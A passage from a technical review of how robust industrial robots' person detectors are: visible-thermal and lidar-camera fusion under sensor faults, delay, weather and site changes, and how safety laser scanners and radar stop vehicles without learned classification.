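The mid-fusion detector on FLIR scored 17.8 when the thermal image was flat, while a colour detector of the same type scored 68.6 on the same colour images. Adding the thermal camera therefore made the system miss many objects that it would have found with the colour camera alone. Late fusion scored about the same as the colour detector on both datasets.

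Early fusion did better than mid fusion on FLIR but worse on M3FD. In the heat-lamp tests, mid fusion lost less performance than early fusion. The results don't support a general ranking of the two, but both can perform much worse than a single camera.

The last row shows the design that Tian, Zhou and colleagues propose. Separate colour and thermal detectors pass each other their most confident candidates at each stage, but keep their own networks and make their own final predictions. A strong colour candidate can therefore be kept even when the thermal image is useless. This design had the highest scores of the five with both images, and scored only slightly below the colour detector when the thermal image was flat.

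In an earlier study by partly the same team, *Learning A Robust RGB-Thermal Detector for Extreme Modality Imbalance*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested CPFM, a strong visible-thermal detector, on pedestrians in the KAIST dataset. Without useful thermal images, its log-average miss rate rose from 7.1% to 30.7% by day and from 5.6% to 80.9% at night. Some of the night-time rise is unavoidable because many of those people are hard to make out in colour, but darkness cannot explain the daytime rise.

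### Detectors built for a missing sensor

Training can make these detectors depend less on heat. Yang and colleagues split some of the training pairs into separate colour and thermal images, so the network had to find people in each one alone. On FLIR images, this raised AP with only the colour image from 18.5 to 37.5, while AP with both images stayed about the same, at 50.1 compared with 49.9. Tian, Yang and colleagues instead lowered the contrast of one image in some training pairs and trained the detector to produce the same output as for the original pair. The daytime miss rate with a flat thermal image fell from 61.1% to 24.7%, and the miss rate with both images also fell.

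Several 2026 detectors go further and change how they process the images when a sensor is missing. Li and colleagues' detector skips the fusion step that handles the finest detail and uses the remaining image for both inputs of the other fusion steps. With only the colour image, it scored 57.5 on the night-time pedestrians, compared with 15.0 for DAMSDet. *Residual Optimal Transport-Based Experts Collaboration Towards Modality-Aware Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that merges features across the two images when it has both, and otherwise combines different features of the one it has. Both designs are useful when a cable breaks or an image is dropped.

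Hidden heat is a different problem from a missing sensor. Li and colleagues tell their detector which images are available, and for a firefighter in a warehouse whose heat is hidden, both are. The thermal image is sharp and shows the shelves, the floor and perhaps other people normally, but it doesn't show the firefighter.

*Robust Pedestrian Detection with Uncertain Modality* (Bie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that classifies each whole image as usable or unusable, so a thermal image that fails to show one person would probably pass. Designs by Li and colleagues and by Tian, Yang and colleagues, among others, weigh the two images separately at each location. They could in principle give more weight to the colour image where a person's heat is missing, but only if they were trained on such cases. A flat grey image is easy to recognise as bad, so good results on flat or missing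 images don't show that a detector will find someone in insulating clothing.

The most obvious remedy is to add images of people whose heat is hidden to the training data. Kim, Shin and colleagues left such images out on purpose, to test whether their method could overcome biased data, so their results don't show how much adding them would help. An operator can collect some fairly easily by filming staff in their work clothing. Covering every combination of clothing, glass and temperature is harder.

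### Workwear, cold stores and warm halls

The firefighting scenes are the closest match to people wearing industrial protective clothing. Bie and colleagues' images, taken over three seasons, also include pedestrians whose heavy winter clothing weakens the heat from their upper bodies, but the researchers did not score them separately. Neither study covers cold stores, furnace halls or machinery that is hot in normal use.

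A rough calculation shows where to expect trouble. Heat flows from the skin through the clothing and then into the surroundings. If the walls are at air temperature, the outside of the clothing is warmer than they are by about

(skin temperature − air temperature) × Rₐ / (Rₐ + R꜀)

where R꜀ is the insulation of the clothing and Rₐ is that of the thin layer of air around it, about 0.1 in the usual units (m²·K/W). The table assumes skin at 33 °C and typical insulation values.

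| Situation | Air temperature | Clothing insulation | Clothing warmer than walls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 20 °C | 0.15 | 5.2 °C |
| Heavy protective clothing | 20 °C | 0.35 | 2.9 °C |
| Cold-store clothing | −20 °C | 0.45 | 9.6 °C |
| Ordinary clothes | 30 °C | 0.15 | 1.2 °C |
| Heavy protective clothing | 30 °C | 0.35 | 0.7 °C |

A cold-store worker should stand out more in a thermal image than someone in ordinary clothes at room temperature. The thick jacket holds back most of the heat, but the air is so cold that the outside of the jacket is still much warmer than the shelves. People are harder to detect when they wear heavy clothing in a warm hall, and harder still if the outer layer is shiny and reflects heat. If the walls are warmer than the clothing, the person appears dark against a bright background, which ordinary street images rarely show.

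The camera that Kim, Shin and colleagues used can register differences below 0.05 °C, so it can measure a difference of 0.7 °C. But if a machine at 130 °C is in view in a hall at 30 °C, a camera using the linear scale described earlier shows a 0.7 °C difference as only about two grey levels.

How much contrast a detector can lose before it misses people depends on its design. Tian, Yang and colleagues halved the contrast of thermal images, then removed it altogether. The miss rate of their own detector, trained in the usual way, rose from 13.5% to 14.3% at half contrast and 70.7% at none. Another detector's miss rate rose from 28.2% to 38.4% at half contrast and 98.3% at none. They did not test levels between half and none, where a person in a warm hall would fall. By the calculation above, warming a hall from 20 °C to 30 °C reduces the contrast of ordinary clothes to less than a quarter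 of its original level.

Pairing the colour camera with a near-infrared camera instead of a thermal one would avoid the dependence on body heat. Near-infrared cameras record reflected light, as colour cameras do, but can use an invisible lamp at night. On Bie and colleagues' pedestrian images, colour alone reached an AP of 77.0, near-infrared alone 72.6, and the two together 91.6. Thermal alone reached 92.8, and colour and thermal together reached 96.1. Insulating clothing does not hide a person from a near-infrared camera, but fog, glare or a printed pattern might affect both the near-infrared and colour cameras at once.

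A site operator can test a visible-thermal detector before relying on it by running it and a colour-only detector on the same recordings, then counting the people that only the colour-only detector finds. The recordings should include the site's heaviest clothing, its warmest days and any glass doors or vehicle cabs. If the count is more than a few, the robot should also stop when the colour-only detector alone reports a person, although this will add that detector's false stops.

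## How do detectors that use lidar or depth cope with noise, delay and a new workplace?

Detectors that combine a camera with lidar often depend on the lidar, much as visible-thermal detectors depend on heat. This matters even without an attack, because lidar distances can be noisy, lidar data can arrive late, and a warehouse looks very different from the streets in most training data. Most tests of these problems use road recordings, but two studies used robots among people, one on a university campus and one in a warehouse.

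### People around a campus robot

*A Comparative Study of 3D Person Detection* (Tamim, Matic-Flierl and Roscher, 2026) compared three detectors trained on recordings that a mobile robot had made indoors and outdoors on a campus. BEVDepth used five cameras covering all directions, PointPillars used lidar, and DAL used both. On the test recordings, average precision was 24.84% with cameras, 58.08% with lidar and 73.18% with both.

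A detection counts toward these scores only if its box overlaps the true 3D box by at least 30%. When the required overlap was raised to 50%, the scores fell to 2.70%, 17.56% and 24.73%. So even the fused detector often found people without locating them precisely, which may be good enough for a robot that keeps a wide distance from people.

Fusion helped most with people who were partly hidden. The table gives AP on a separate set of recordings, used for validation.

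| How hidden the person was | Cameras | Lidar | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hidden | 49.0 | 69.0 | 84.1 |
| Partly hidden | 14.6 | 37.9 | 63.6 |
| Heavily hidden | 6.2 | 21.6 | 39.0 |

The fused detector scored 15 points higher than the lidar detector for people in full view, 26 points higher for people partly hidden and 17 points higher for people heavily hidden. It also scored higher at every distance, with 87.7% against 72.1% within 3 m and 67.0% against 47.2% beyond 7 m. But it scored only 48.2% for heavily hidden people within 3 m, where a robot has little time to react.

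The test counted only people within 25 m who had more than ten lidar points on them. This left out anyone the lidar barely recorded, for whom a camera would be most useful.

### Faults in one sensor

Tamim and colleagues then simulated sensor faults in the validation recordings at three levels of severity. The table gives AP at the highest level. Where a fault does not affect a single-sensor detector's data, the table repeats that detector's normal score.

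| Simulated fault | Cameras | Lidar | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.06 | 51.47 | 64.27 |
| Random errors of about 10 cm in all lidar points | 30.06 | 29.39 | 12.80 |
| Lidar data ten frames old | 30.06 | not tested | 20.78 |
| Part of the lidar's field of view lost | 30.06 | 9.96 | 16.67 |
| Clusters of lidar points missing | 30.06 | 36.71 | 55.78 |
| Interference from other lidars | 30.06 | 8.09 | 60.94 |
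| Noisy camera images | 1.82 | 51.47 | 64.21 |
| Fog in the camera images only | 9.09 | 51.47 | 64.01 |
| Camera images ten frames old | not tested | 51.47 | 64.18 |

The fused detector scored well above lidar alone when the lidar points had errors of 2 cm (62.98% against 43.33%), but below it at 6 cm (27.93% against 40.16%) and far below it at 10 cm. Makers usually quote errors of a few centimetres for lidars of this kind, so 10 cm, the highest level tested, represents a damaged or badly disturbed sensor.

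The fused detector also scored below the camera detector under noise, delay and a lost field of view, even though the camera images were intact. The camera detector was normally the weakest of the three.

Camera faults hardly affected the fused detector. Noise that almost disabled the camera detector lowered the fused detector's score by 0.06 points. Tamim and colleagues explain that DAL doesn't use image features to predict a box's position and size, so positions come mainly from the lidar.

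Here the lidar could make up for poor images, but not the other way round, so the sensors lacked true redundancy, which requires each to be able to take over from the other. Testing only camera faults would have hidden this dependence on lidar, because the score stayed steady when the camera failed.

Much of the fused detector's lead over PointPillars may come from a better lidar network rather than from the images. When the images were too noisy for the camera detector to use, the fused detector still scored almost 13 points more than PointPillars. Running DAL without images would help to settle this, but the study reports no such test.

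Network design may also explain the sharp drop under noise. DAL sorts lidar points into cells 5 cm wide, so a 10 cm error moves most points into the wrong cell. PointPillars uses columns 16 cm wide. If cell size is the cause, a fused detector with coarser cells might handle noise better.

Interference from other lidars had the opposite result. It disturbed only 2% of the points but cut the lidar detector's AP to 8.09%, while the fused detector lost about three AP points. This finding is useful for a hall with several robots, although the better lidar network could again partly explain the smaller loss.

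Removing 6% of the lidar detector's points at random lowered its AP by almost nine percentage points, but removing 30% lowered it by less than two more. Other mild faults also left AP at 42% to 43%. Some step in preparing the altered data may have reduced all these scores, in which case the lidar detector is more robust than the table suggests.

The study used one model for each type of sensor, so it cannot fully separate the effect of the sensors from that of the networks. All the faults were simulated, and the fog affected only the camera images, whereas real fog or smoke would weaken the lidar data too.

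### Losing most or all of a sensor

Larger tests on road data showed the same one-sided dependence in many designs. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, compared detectors that combine cameras and lidar, removing one sensor at a time. The scores are mean average precision over all object types, from 0 to 100.

| Detectors | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
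|---|---|---|---|
| Seven standard fused designs | 66.8 to 70.9 | 0.0 to 0.1 | 56.2 to 62.4 |
| Three earlier designs that cope with missing sensors | 69.7 to 70.5 | 37.8 to 41.0 | 61.0 to 62.1 |
| Three standard designs with the new method | 68.3 to 69.3 | 32.8 to 34.7 | 63.6 to 65.7 |

Without lidar, the standard designs found almost nothing, although a detector that uses only cameras scored 34.3 on the same data. The new method, Grace-BEV, adds a second way of processing the images that doesn't need lidar. It starts with a detector already trained on cameras alone and learns how much to rely on each path. Without lidar, one of the repaired detectors scored 32.8 and the camera detector it was built on scored 32.6, so the repair performs about as well as a separate camera detector would.

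Training has to include examples with each sensor missing. Zhang, Wang and Zuo removed the lidar from a quarter of the training examples and the cameras from another quarter. If they never removed the lidar in training, the detector scored only 5.2 when tested without it. Never removing the cameras lowered the score without cameras from 63.6 to 34.8. But removing sensors during training was not enough by itself. In one standard design, it raised the score without lidar to only 12.1 and lowered the normal score from 66.9 to 56.1.

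A partial loss can be much less serious. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) tested BEVFusion, one of the standard designs, without retraining it. When they removed 90% of the lidar points at random, its score fell from 68.5 to 50.1. Fusion still helped, since lidar alone scored 34.1 with the same loss and cameras alone scored 35.6. Blurring parts of the camera images lowered the fused score only to 65.7.

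BEVFusion can score 50 with a tenth of its lidar points but zero with none. This is probably because removing points at random leaves a few on most nearby objects, enough to work out the distance of something the camera shows clearly. Losing a whole region is worse. When Zhang, Wang and Zuo limited the lidar to a 120-degree slice, a third of the circle, BEVFusion scored 20.2, about 30% of its normal level. It must have found very little outside that slice, even though the cameras still covered the whole scene.

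A pallet or a dirty cover in front of a robot's lidar causes this second kind of loss, so the robot should treat any direction without lidar data as unseen, even if its cameras face that way.

### Old data and shifted sensors

Late data harms detection partly because people move. The campus recordings contain about 14 samples per second, so ten frames last roughly 0.7 seconds if each sample is one frame. Someone walking at 1.5 m per second covers about a metre in that time. Under the 30% overlap rule, a box 0.6 m wide fails once it is 32 cm to one side, a distance that person walks in about 0.2 seconds.

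A detector that receives lidar data late may therefore report the right number of people in the wrong places. The test counts each error of this kind as both a miss and a false detection. The error may be harmless for a slow robot with a margin of a metre or two, but for a fast one it can be as bad as missing the person.

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports how sensor delays affect the detection of pedestrians from cars. Delaying the lidar by one frame lowered pedestrian AP from 87.6% to 34.2% for an early-fusion detector and from 88.1% to 57.2% for BEVFusion. Delaying the camera by up to five frames had almost no effect on the early-fusion detector and a slight effect on BEVFusion.

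The first detector's recordings run at about ten frames per second, so the delay was a tenth of a second. A pedestrian moves about 15 cm in that time, but a car at 36 km/h moves a metre, which probably explains much of the loss. Delaying both of BEVFusion's sensors by one frame lowered AP for cars further, from 88.8% to 9.6%. Outdated positions can therefore greatly reduce AP even when the two sensors' data match.

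A vehicle can measure its own movement and correct late lidar data for it. *AsyncBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this correction helps CMT, a camera-lidar detector. The paper counted any object faster than 0.2 m per second as moving. The table gives mean average precision across all object types.

| Objects and correction | No delay | 0.25 s | 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still objects, no correction | 61.0 | 32.2 | 22.8 |
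| Still objects, vehicle's movement corrected | 61.0 | 59.8 | 58.6 |
| Moving objects, no correction | 36.8 | 16.4 | 9.0 |
| Moving objects, vehicle's movement corrected | 36.8 | 21.1 | 11.9 |
| Moving objects, AsyncBEV | 36.8 | 35.4 | 32.3 |

Correcting for the vehicle's movement almost solved the problem for still objects but did little for moving ones, which would include people walking past a robot. AsyncBEV adds a small network that estimates a speed and direction for each spot on a map of the scene. It then shifts the old data by

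shift = estimated velocity × delay

so it changes nothing when there is no delay. The shift recovered most of the loss.

*Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (Fan, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler approach, developed for the self-driving company Zoox. The researchers give the network the age of each lidar and radar point relative to the camera image, and train it on delays like those in real vehicles. When Wang, Caesar and colleagues added this idea to CMT, CMT scored 27.1 on moving objects with a half-second delay, compared with 32.3 for AsyncBEV. Its score without a delay fell from 36.8 to 34.7.

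Both methods require an accurate age for the data. If a robot's software timestamps a scan when it arrives instead of when the lidar takes it, the recorded delay may be close to zero, and the correction will then do almost nothing.

Sensors can also shift relative to each other after a knock. Small simulated shifts left the campus robot's fused detector at about 64%, as expected, since it barely reacts to its images. *DSERT-RoLL*, a road dataset with an unusually wide range of sensors, includes a similar test of a five-sensor detector. Random errors of 5 cm and 5 degrees lowered its AP for vehicles only from 90.30% to 88.98% in clear weather and from 71.42% to 68.46% in fog. Detection of people might suffer more, because an error of 5 degrees shifts a point 10 m away by 87 cm, which is more than the width of a person.

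### Rain, snow and difficult light

Bad weather is mostly a problem for robots in yards and loading areas, though steam and dust can have similar effects indoors. The five-sensor detector in *DSERT-RoLL* uses lidar, radar, a colour camera, a thermal camera and an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. The table compares its AP for pedestrians with that of other detectors on the same data.

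| Sensors (detector) | Clear | Light rain | Light snow | Low light | Strong contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar (VoxelNeXt) | 26.51 | 61.14 | 72.54 | 33.56 | 15.90 |
| Lidar and colour (LoGoNet) | 24.77 | 48.70 | 81.38 | 30.82 | 11.52 |
| Lidar, radar, colour and thermal (SAMFusion) | 21.09 | 43.60 | 64.34 | 17.49 | 11.51 |
| All five | 28.67 | 55.64 | 55.09 | 25.40 | 45.46 |

Adding sensors did not reliably improve pedestrian detection. A detector using lidar alone beat one using all five sensors in light rain, light snow and low light. The five-sensor detector was much better in scenes with both very dark and very bright areas, and slightly better in clear weather.

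These numbers are unstable, however. Most detectors did far better in snow than in clear weather, which suggests that the snow scenes contain few pedestrians or ones that are easy to detect. HEDNet, another detector that uses only lidar, scored 93.33% in light snow but 35.26% in light rain, so the choice of network mattered as much as the choice of sensors. The test scenes in fog, heavy rain and heavy snow contained no pedestrians. The five-sensor detector was the best at detecting vehicles in every kind of weather, but this does not show that it is also the best at detecting people.

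*SAMFusion* (2025) reports that its detector improved pedestrian detection at 50 to 80 m by up to 34.85% by day and 17.03% at night compared with other methods. It also found that existing detectors that use lidar and colour did significantly worse in snow and fog than in clear weather. SAMFusion's advantage did not carry over to the newer dataset, where it scored below VoxelNeXt in every column of the table.

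*RAF* (2026) describes adding a camera to two detectors that already combined lidar and radar. Accuracy improved in normal weather, but in bad weather it improved only slightly or fell.

In Zhang, Wang and Zuo's tests with simulated weather, the standard fused designs did better than a lidar detector in thick fog but worse in heavy snow. In the second-heaviest snow, which disturbed both sensors, the lidar detector scored 11.9 and the fused designs scored between 6.4 and 7.6. In the thickest fog, the lidar detector scored 34.7 and the fused designs scored between 45.7 and 50.5. In the darkest night scenes, the fused designs scored 60 or more, while a camera detector fell to 2.0. All these scores cover every type of object, not just people.

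### From the road to a warehouse

*Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics* (Linder, Vaskevicius and colleagues, 2021) is the best comparison from an industrial site, though it is now five years old. The team recorded over 55 hours with Bosch's mobile robots and hand-labelled two scenes from a food factory's warehouse. In the first, a stationary robot recorded people pushing carts and pallet trucks in an open area, where some people sat or knelt. In the second, a robot drove through a narrow storage room with one or two upright people, often close to shelves or walls.

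A detection counted as correct if it was within half a metre of the person's true position on the floor. The table gives AP for some of the detectors.

| Detector and training data | Open area | Storage room |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar: PartA2-Net, road data | 87.8 | 67.0 |
| Lidar: PointPillars, road data | 77.5 | 72.8 |
| Lidar: SECOND, road data | 82.3 | 87.5 |
| Lidar: SECOND-DV, road data | 82.9 | 90.4 |
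| Lidar: SECOND-DV, warehouse data | 94.4 | 97.9 |
| Laser scanner near the floor: DR-SPAAM | 74.4 | 91.2 |
| Colour and depth: RGB-D YOLO | 91.1 | 99.0 |

Two of the four road-trained lidar detectors lost accuracy in the storage room, and two gained. PartA2-Net, which lost the most, still found most of the people but reported many more who weren't there. These errors would mostly have made a robot stop needlessly. An older lidar method that first groups nearby points missed people, and its AP fell from 77.1% to 12.6%. Its grouping failed when someone stood close to a wall or to the robot's handlebar.

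Rankings from road tests predicted warehouse performance poorly. PointPillars had beaten SECOND on two road datasets but did worse than SECOND in both warehouse scenes. In the storage room, DR-SPAAM beat all four road-trained lidar detectors, although its scanner measures only one flat slice near the floor. In the open area, carts, brooms and the forks of other vehicles often blocked that slice.

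The researchers retrained SECOND-DV on data from the same warehouse without labelling any lidar scans by hand. They used the colour-and-depth detector to mark people in about 27,000 frames, then transferred its 3D boxes to the lidar data. Retraining improved SECOND-DV by 11.5 points in the open area and 7.5 in the storage room. In the open area, it also found more people than the colour-and-depth detector.

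The gain from retraining depends on the threshold, though. Linder and colleagues also looked for the single threshold at which each detector best balanced misses against false detections. Across both scenes, the retrained detector scored 0.87 out of 1 on this balance and the road-trained one scored 0.88. The retrained detector did well in each scene separately, so its best threshold probably differed between the scenes. A robot using one fixed threshold in both rooms would not get the full benefit of retraining.

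Only detectors that used both colour and depth appeared to reliably find people sitting, kneeling or lying on the floor, but the researchers judged this by looking at the results and gave no separate scores for these postures. They also found that strong colour-and-depth detectors had no trouble with unusual protective clothing, provided the networks were first trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs.

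Performance also depends on how a detector uses depth. A simple method finds a person in the colour image, then reads the distance from the depth pixels inside the box around them. If a cart covers much of the person, most of those pixels belong to the cart, and the method gets the person's position wrong. This method reached 93.1% in the storage room but 68.7% in the crowded open area. RGB-D YOLO, which merges colour and depth features inside the network, reached 91.1% in the same crowded area.

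### Merging the detections

Linder and colleagues also merged finished detections from several sensors, treating any two within half a metre of each other as the same person. On the same measure, which balances misses against false detections, the colour-and-depth detector alone scored 0.94. Adding the retrained lidar detector lowered the score to 0.93, and adding the floor-level laser scanner as well lowered it to 0.89. Merging could find more people, but it also added the weaker sensors' false detections.

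This is the same trade-off as with the OR rule, and a measure that weighs misses and false detections equally is poorly suited to judging it. The researchers do not compare misses at the same number of false stops, so the scores don't show whether the merged system was safer.

Using lidar only outside the depth camera's view kept the score at 0.94, which was almost guaranteed because the test covered only the 86 degrees within that view. The arrangement still makes sense for a robot that needs to detect people on all sides. But it discards lidar detections inside the shared view, so lidar cannot compensate when the colour-and-depth detector misses a person there.

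The two labelled scenes last three minutes in total and come from one warehouse, which also supplied the retraining data. The test excluded people with fewer than seven lidar points on them. The results are good evidence that a change of site can worsen a detector's performance, but they cannot be used to estimate the miss rate in another building.

### Other machines and other viewpoints

Road data differs from robot data in how far away objects are and in the lidar setup. *UADA3D* (2024) describes recordings from a delivery robot on pavements, where most pedestrians were within 10 m and nothing was further away than 15 m. Road datasets contain many more distant objects. The robot's lidar was also mounted in a different position from a car's and had only 16 beams.

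According to *2D vs. 3D LiDAR-based Person Detection on Mobile Robots* (2021), the campus robot has two 16-beam lidars, one high and one low, each recording about 18,000 points per scan. Each scan in a widely used road dataset contains about 30,000 points but covers a larger area much more sparsely. A network trained on one kind of scan and used on the other has to recognise people from quite different patterns of points.

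Indoor scenes can be harder even for the same robot. In *JRDB* (2019), which introduced the campus recordings, two 3D detectors did better outdoors than indoors. The researchers suspected this was because people stand closer together indoors and more objects hide them.

Industrial machines can differ even more from cars. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) describes a lidar mounted on a crane 2.94 m above the floor to detect people up to 4.5 m away. From above, the head and shoulders can hide most of the body, so the outline is very different from those in road data. The researchers adapted existing detectors using their own recordings from the site.

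A robot's own movement can degrade the data from its depth camera. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose stereo depth camera produced noisy data while the robot was moving and lost the outline of the person in front of it. The team instead used a neural network to estimate depth from the ordinary colour image, which gave the sharp outlines their controller needed.

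This solution reduces redundancy because the robot's colour and depth images now come from the same lens. Darkness, glare or dirt on the lens affects both images, and a printed pattern might too. If a data sheet lists only colour and depth as inputs, this robot could look the same as one with two independent sensors, so a buyer has to ask how it measures depth.

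## Does it help to use depth or lidar without a learned person detector?

The lidar and depth detectors described so far use a trained network to decide whether a shape is a person. A robot can also use the measured distances directly, without a network, and stop when anything comes too close. Automated warehouse vehicles and forklifts already do this with safety laser scanners. A printed pattern may change how much laser light a pair of trousers reflects, but it can't lower a person score, because the scanner doesn't compute one.

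### From a distance to a stop

SICK's *nanoScan3 Pro I/O* (2024), the manual for a small safety laser scanner, describes how this works. A rotating mirror sends short infrared pulses across a flat slice of the surroundings, 275 degrees wide, once every 30 milliseconds. Like other lidars, the scanner measures the distance in each direction. When setting up the vehicle, an engineer draws a protective field, the area that has to stay empty while the vehicle moves. In simplified form, the scanner then applies one rule in every direction:

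stop if measured distance < distance to the edge of the field

Detection depends only on where an object is, how big it is and how much light it returns. At the setting for detecting legs, the scanner picks up anything at least 7 cm wide within 3 m, and at 3 m neighbouring pulses land about 9 mm apart. By default, the scanner checks two scans before it switches off its safety output, which takes up to 70 milliseconds, and the vehicle's controller then brakes.

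IEC (2025) makes the same distinction in the published scope of IEC 61496-3, its standard for devices of this kind. The standard covers detecting objects in a zone but not complex classification of those objects.

SICK's *safeVisionary2* (2024) describes a safety-rated 3D camera that measures depth by timing reflected light and checks a volume of space instead of a flat slice. It detects a leg up to 2 m away and, in an extended mode, a whole body up to 4 m away.

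The field has to be long enough for the vehicle to stop inside it. The table applies SICK's formula for the laser scanner to a hypothetical robot that brakes at 1 m/s² and whose controller takes 0.1 seconds to react.

| Part of the field's length | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while the scanner reacts | 7 cm | 14 cm |
| Distance covered while the controller reacts | 10 cm | 20 cm |
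| Braking distance | 50 cm | 200 cm |
| Allowance for measurement error | 6.5 cm | 6.5 cm |
| Allowance for feet in front of the measured leg | 15 cm | 15 cm |
| Allowance for worn brakes (invented, a tenth of braking distance) | 5 cm | 20 cm |
| Total | 93.5 cm | 275.5 cm |
| Total with a strong reflector nearby (35 cm extra) | 128.5 cm | 310.5 cm |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the faster robot needs a field almost three times as long. With a strong reflector nearby, it would need a field longer than the 3 m this scanner can protect.

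### One person in patterned clothing, two designs

Suppose the slower robot drives down an aisle towards someone standing with their back to it, wearing a patterned suit optimised against its camera detector. In the first design, the robot stops only if that detector reports a person within 2 m with a score of at least 0.6. The suit keeps the score at 0.2 throughout the approach, so the controller never receives a bounding box and the robot hits the person at 1 m/s.

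In the second design, the robot has the laser scanner but no person detector. At 3 m the scanner measures the person's shins, but they are outside the field, so the robot keeps going. At 93.5 cm the shins are inside the field. The robot travels another 67 cm while reacting and braking, and stops about 27 cm from the person's legs.

The second robot would do the same for a person in plain clothes, a chair or a pallet. It would also stop for a worker carrying a carton, the case where the learned lidar detectors failed, because the scanner measures the worker's legs. In the warehouse study, carts often hid people's legs from a floor-level scanner, but a cart inside the protective field would itself trigger the stop.

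### How someone can still escape the zone

A pattern's design has no effect on the scanner, but its material might. The laser scanner can detect a surface only if it returns at least 1.8% as much light as a standard white one, and the minimum for the 3D camera is 4%. Neither device detects transparent objects, and SICK tells scanner users to keep mirrors and other highly reflective objects out of the field.

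In principle, someone could therefore wear trousers that absorb nearly all near-infrared light, or trousers covered in smooth metal film, like parts of the visible-thermal suit, which would reflect the pulses in another direction. Creased cloth faces many directions, so hiding both legs would probably be hard. None of the clothing studies described earlier tried this on a safety scanner.

Retroreflectors, which send light straight back to its source, are a more ordinary problem. According to SICK, one at the height of the scanner's slice and within 6 m of the field can delay or prevent the detection of a person, which is why the table includes an extra 35 cm. The 3D camera has a similar weakness. If strong reflectors or spotlights are in view and the field extends 1.5 m or more, the field has to be at least 70 cm high. Reflective strips on workwear therefore belong in any site test.

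Both sensors leave some areas uncovered. A horizontal lidar scan 15 cm above the floor misses an outstretched arm or the head of someone bending down from a platform. It detects a person lying on the floor, provided the scan is nowhere higher than 20 cm, without the training examples of lying people that learned detectors needed. The 3D camera covers more height but only 68 degrees of width, and it leaves a gap between the vehicle and the start of the field. SICK asks for a warning signal when the vehicle sets off and limits the approach speed to 0.3 m/s.

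The formula for moving vehicles also ignores the person's speed because, SICK explains, it assumes people notice the danger and stand still. For fixed machines, SICK uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. If someone walks towards the slower robot at that speed, the two meet less than 0.4 seconds after the person enters the field, while the robot is still moving at 0.8 m/s. A person stepping out from behind a shelf while looking at a phone could easily do this.

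People also sometimes draw the fields at the wrong size, which is why DGUV, the German accident insurance organisation, studied laser scanners on vehicles. It found that scanners measure very imprecisely at the edges of objects, which makes the maker's safety allowances important.

Many disturbances at least tend to make these devices trigger a stop. Evenly spread dirt on the scanner's cover does not reduce detection until it blocks more than 30% of the light, and heavy dirt makes the scanner report an error and switch off its output. SICK describes stray lasers, strong lamps and sunlight mainly as causes of needless stops. Smoke, however, can keep the scanner from detecting a person in time.

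Robots with the same sensor can also interfere with one another. The scanner uses a special pulse technique that makes this unlikely, and SICK recommends mounting the devices at different heights or tilting them slightly if many share a space. The IEC (2025) standard includes tests for interference between two 3D devices of the same design and for light that reaches the sensor by several paths. These precautions and tests address accidental interference, so they don't show how a safety scanner would respond to the deliberate laser attacks described earlier.

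SICK gives the scanner's probability of a dangerous failure as 8 in 100 million per hour. This figure covers faults in the device. It doesn't include misses caused by very dark trousers, a badly drawn field or glass in front of a person, so it can't be compared with a person detector's miss rate.

### Radar in dust and smoke

Radar uses radio waves, so clothing colour and airborne dust have little effect on it. Leuze's *Sensor LBK SBV (9 meters range sensors)*, the manual for a safety radar, lists immunity to dust and smoke as a feature. It also allows outdoor use, which SICK rules out for both devices above. The radar stops the machine when it detects motion inside a set field, up to 9 m away. On a mobile machine, it works for speeds between 0.1 and 4 m/s.

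Metal objects in view can weaken the radar's detection, and it cannot detect someone who is motionless and not breathing unless the user switches on an option for static objects. Another setting makes the radar react only to targets that reflect more than a chosen amount of radio energy. Leuze warns that with this setting, the radar is no longer guaranteed to detect people.

Inxpect (2023), which makes a similar radar, explains that how well the radar detects an object depends on the object's material, size and position. Its manual defines a "tolerance area" in which whether the radar detects a moving person depends on those characteristics. The field has to be set so that nobody's safety depends on detection in that area.

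### The cost of stopping for everything

A protective field does not distinguish between workers and pallets. For a vehicle 80 cm wide, SICK's formula for the laser scanner gives a field 123 cm wide, or 193 cm with strong reflectors nearby. Any large enough object that enters this strip at scan height stops the vehicle, whether it is a leg, a broom or loose packaging.

Some stops are not caused by an object. SICK's *outdoorScan3 Core I/O* (2022) notes that strong vibration, for instance on a vehicle without suspension, can make a scanner stop the machine when nobody is in the field. Requiring more scans before a stop filters out brief disturbances such as dust. But at the highest setting, 16 scans, the small scanner takes up to 490 milliseconds to respond instead of 70. A robot moving at 1 m/s then needs a field 42 cm longer, which detects more pallets.

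Few counts of needless stops seem to have been published, so these numbers are invented. If a robot stops 300 times in an eight-hour shift and loses eight seconds each time, it stands still for 40 minutes, or about 8% of the shift. Staff under pressure to recover that time may shrink the field, which reduces everyone's protection.

A robot can avoid some unnecessary stops without a person detector. It can slow down for every object in an outer zone and stop only for objects in an inner one, as Texas Instruments (2025) describes for an industrial robot with radar. The scanner can store many fields and switch between them, so the protective field can shrink as the robot slows. At 0.3 m/s, the robot in the example needs a field only about 32 cm long. It can then slowly approach a pallet that would have stopped it at full speed, and pass it if there is enough room at the side.

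Leuze advertises that still objects can remain in the area its radar monitors, so radar can also help around a fixed machine with pallets nearby. But a moving robot approaches a parked pallet and a standing person in the same way, so motion alone does not distinguish them.

A robot that slows for every pallet still loses time. Operators would like it to slow only for people, which requires a sensor that can tell people from pallets. A separate specification for such sensors, IEC TS 62998-1 (IEC, 2019), covers distinguishing people from other objects. It also covers outdoor environmental influences, which the scanner standard leaves out.

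### A detector that adds caution, or one that cancels a stop

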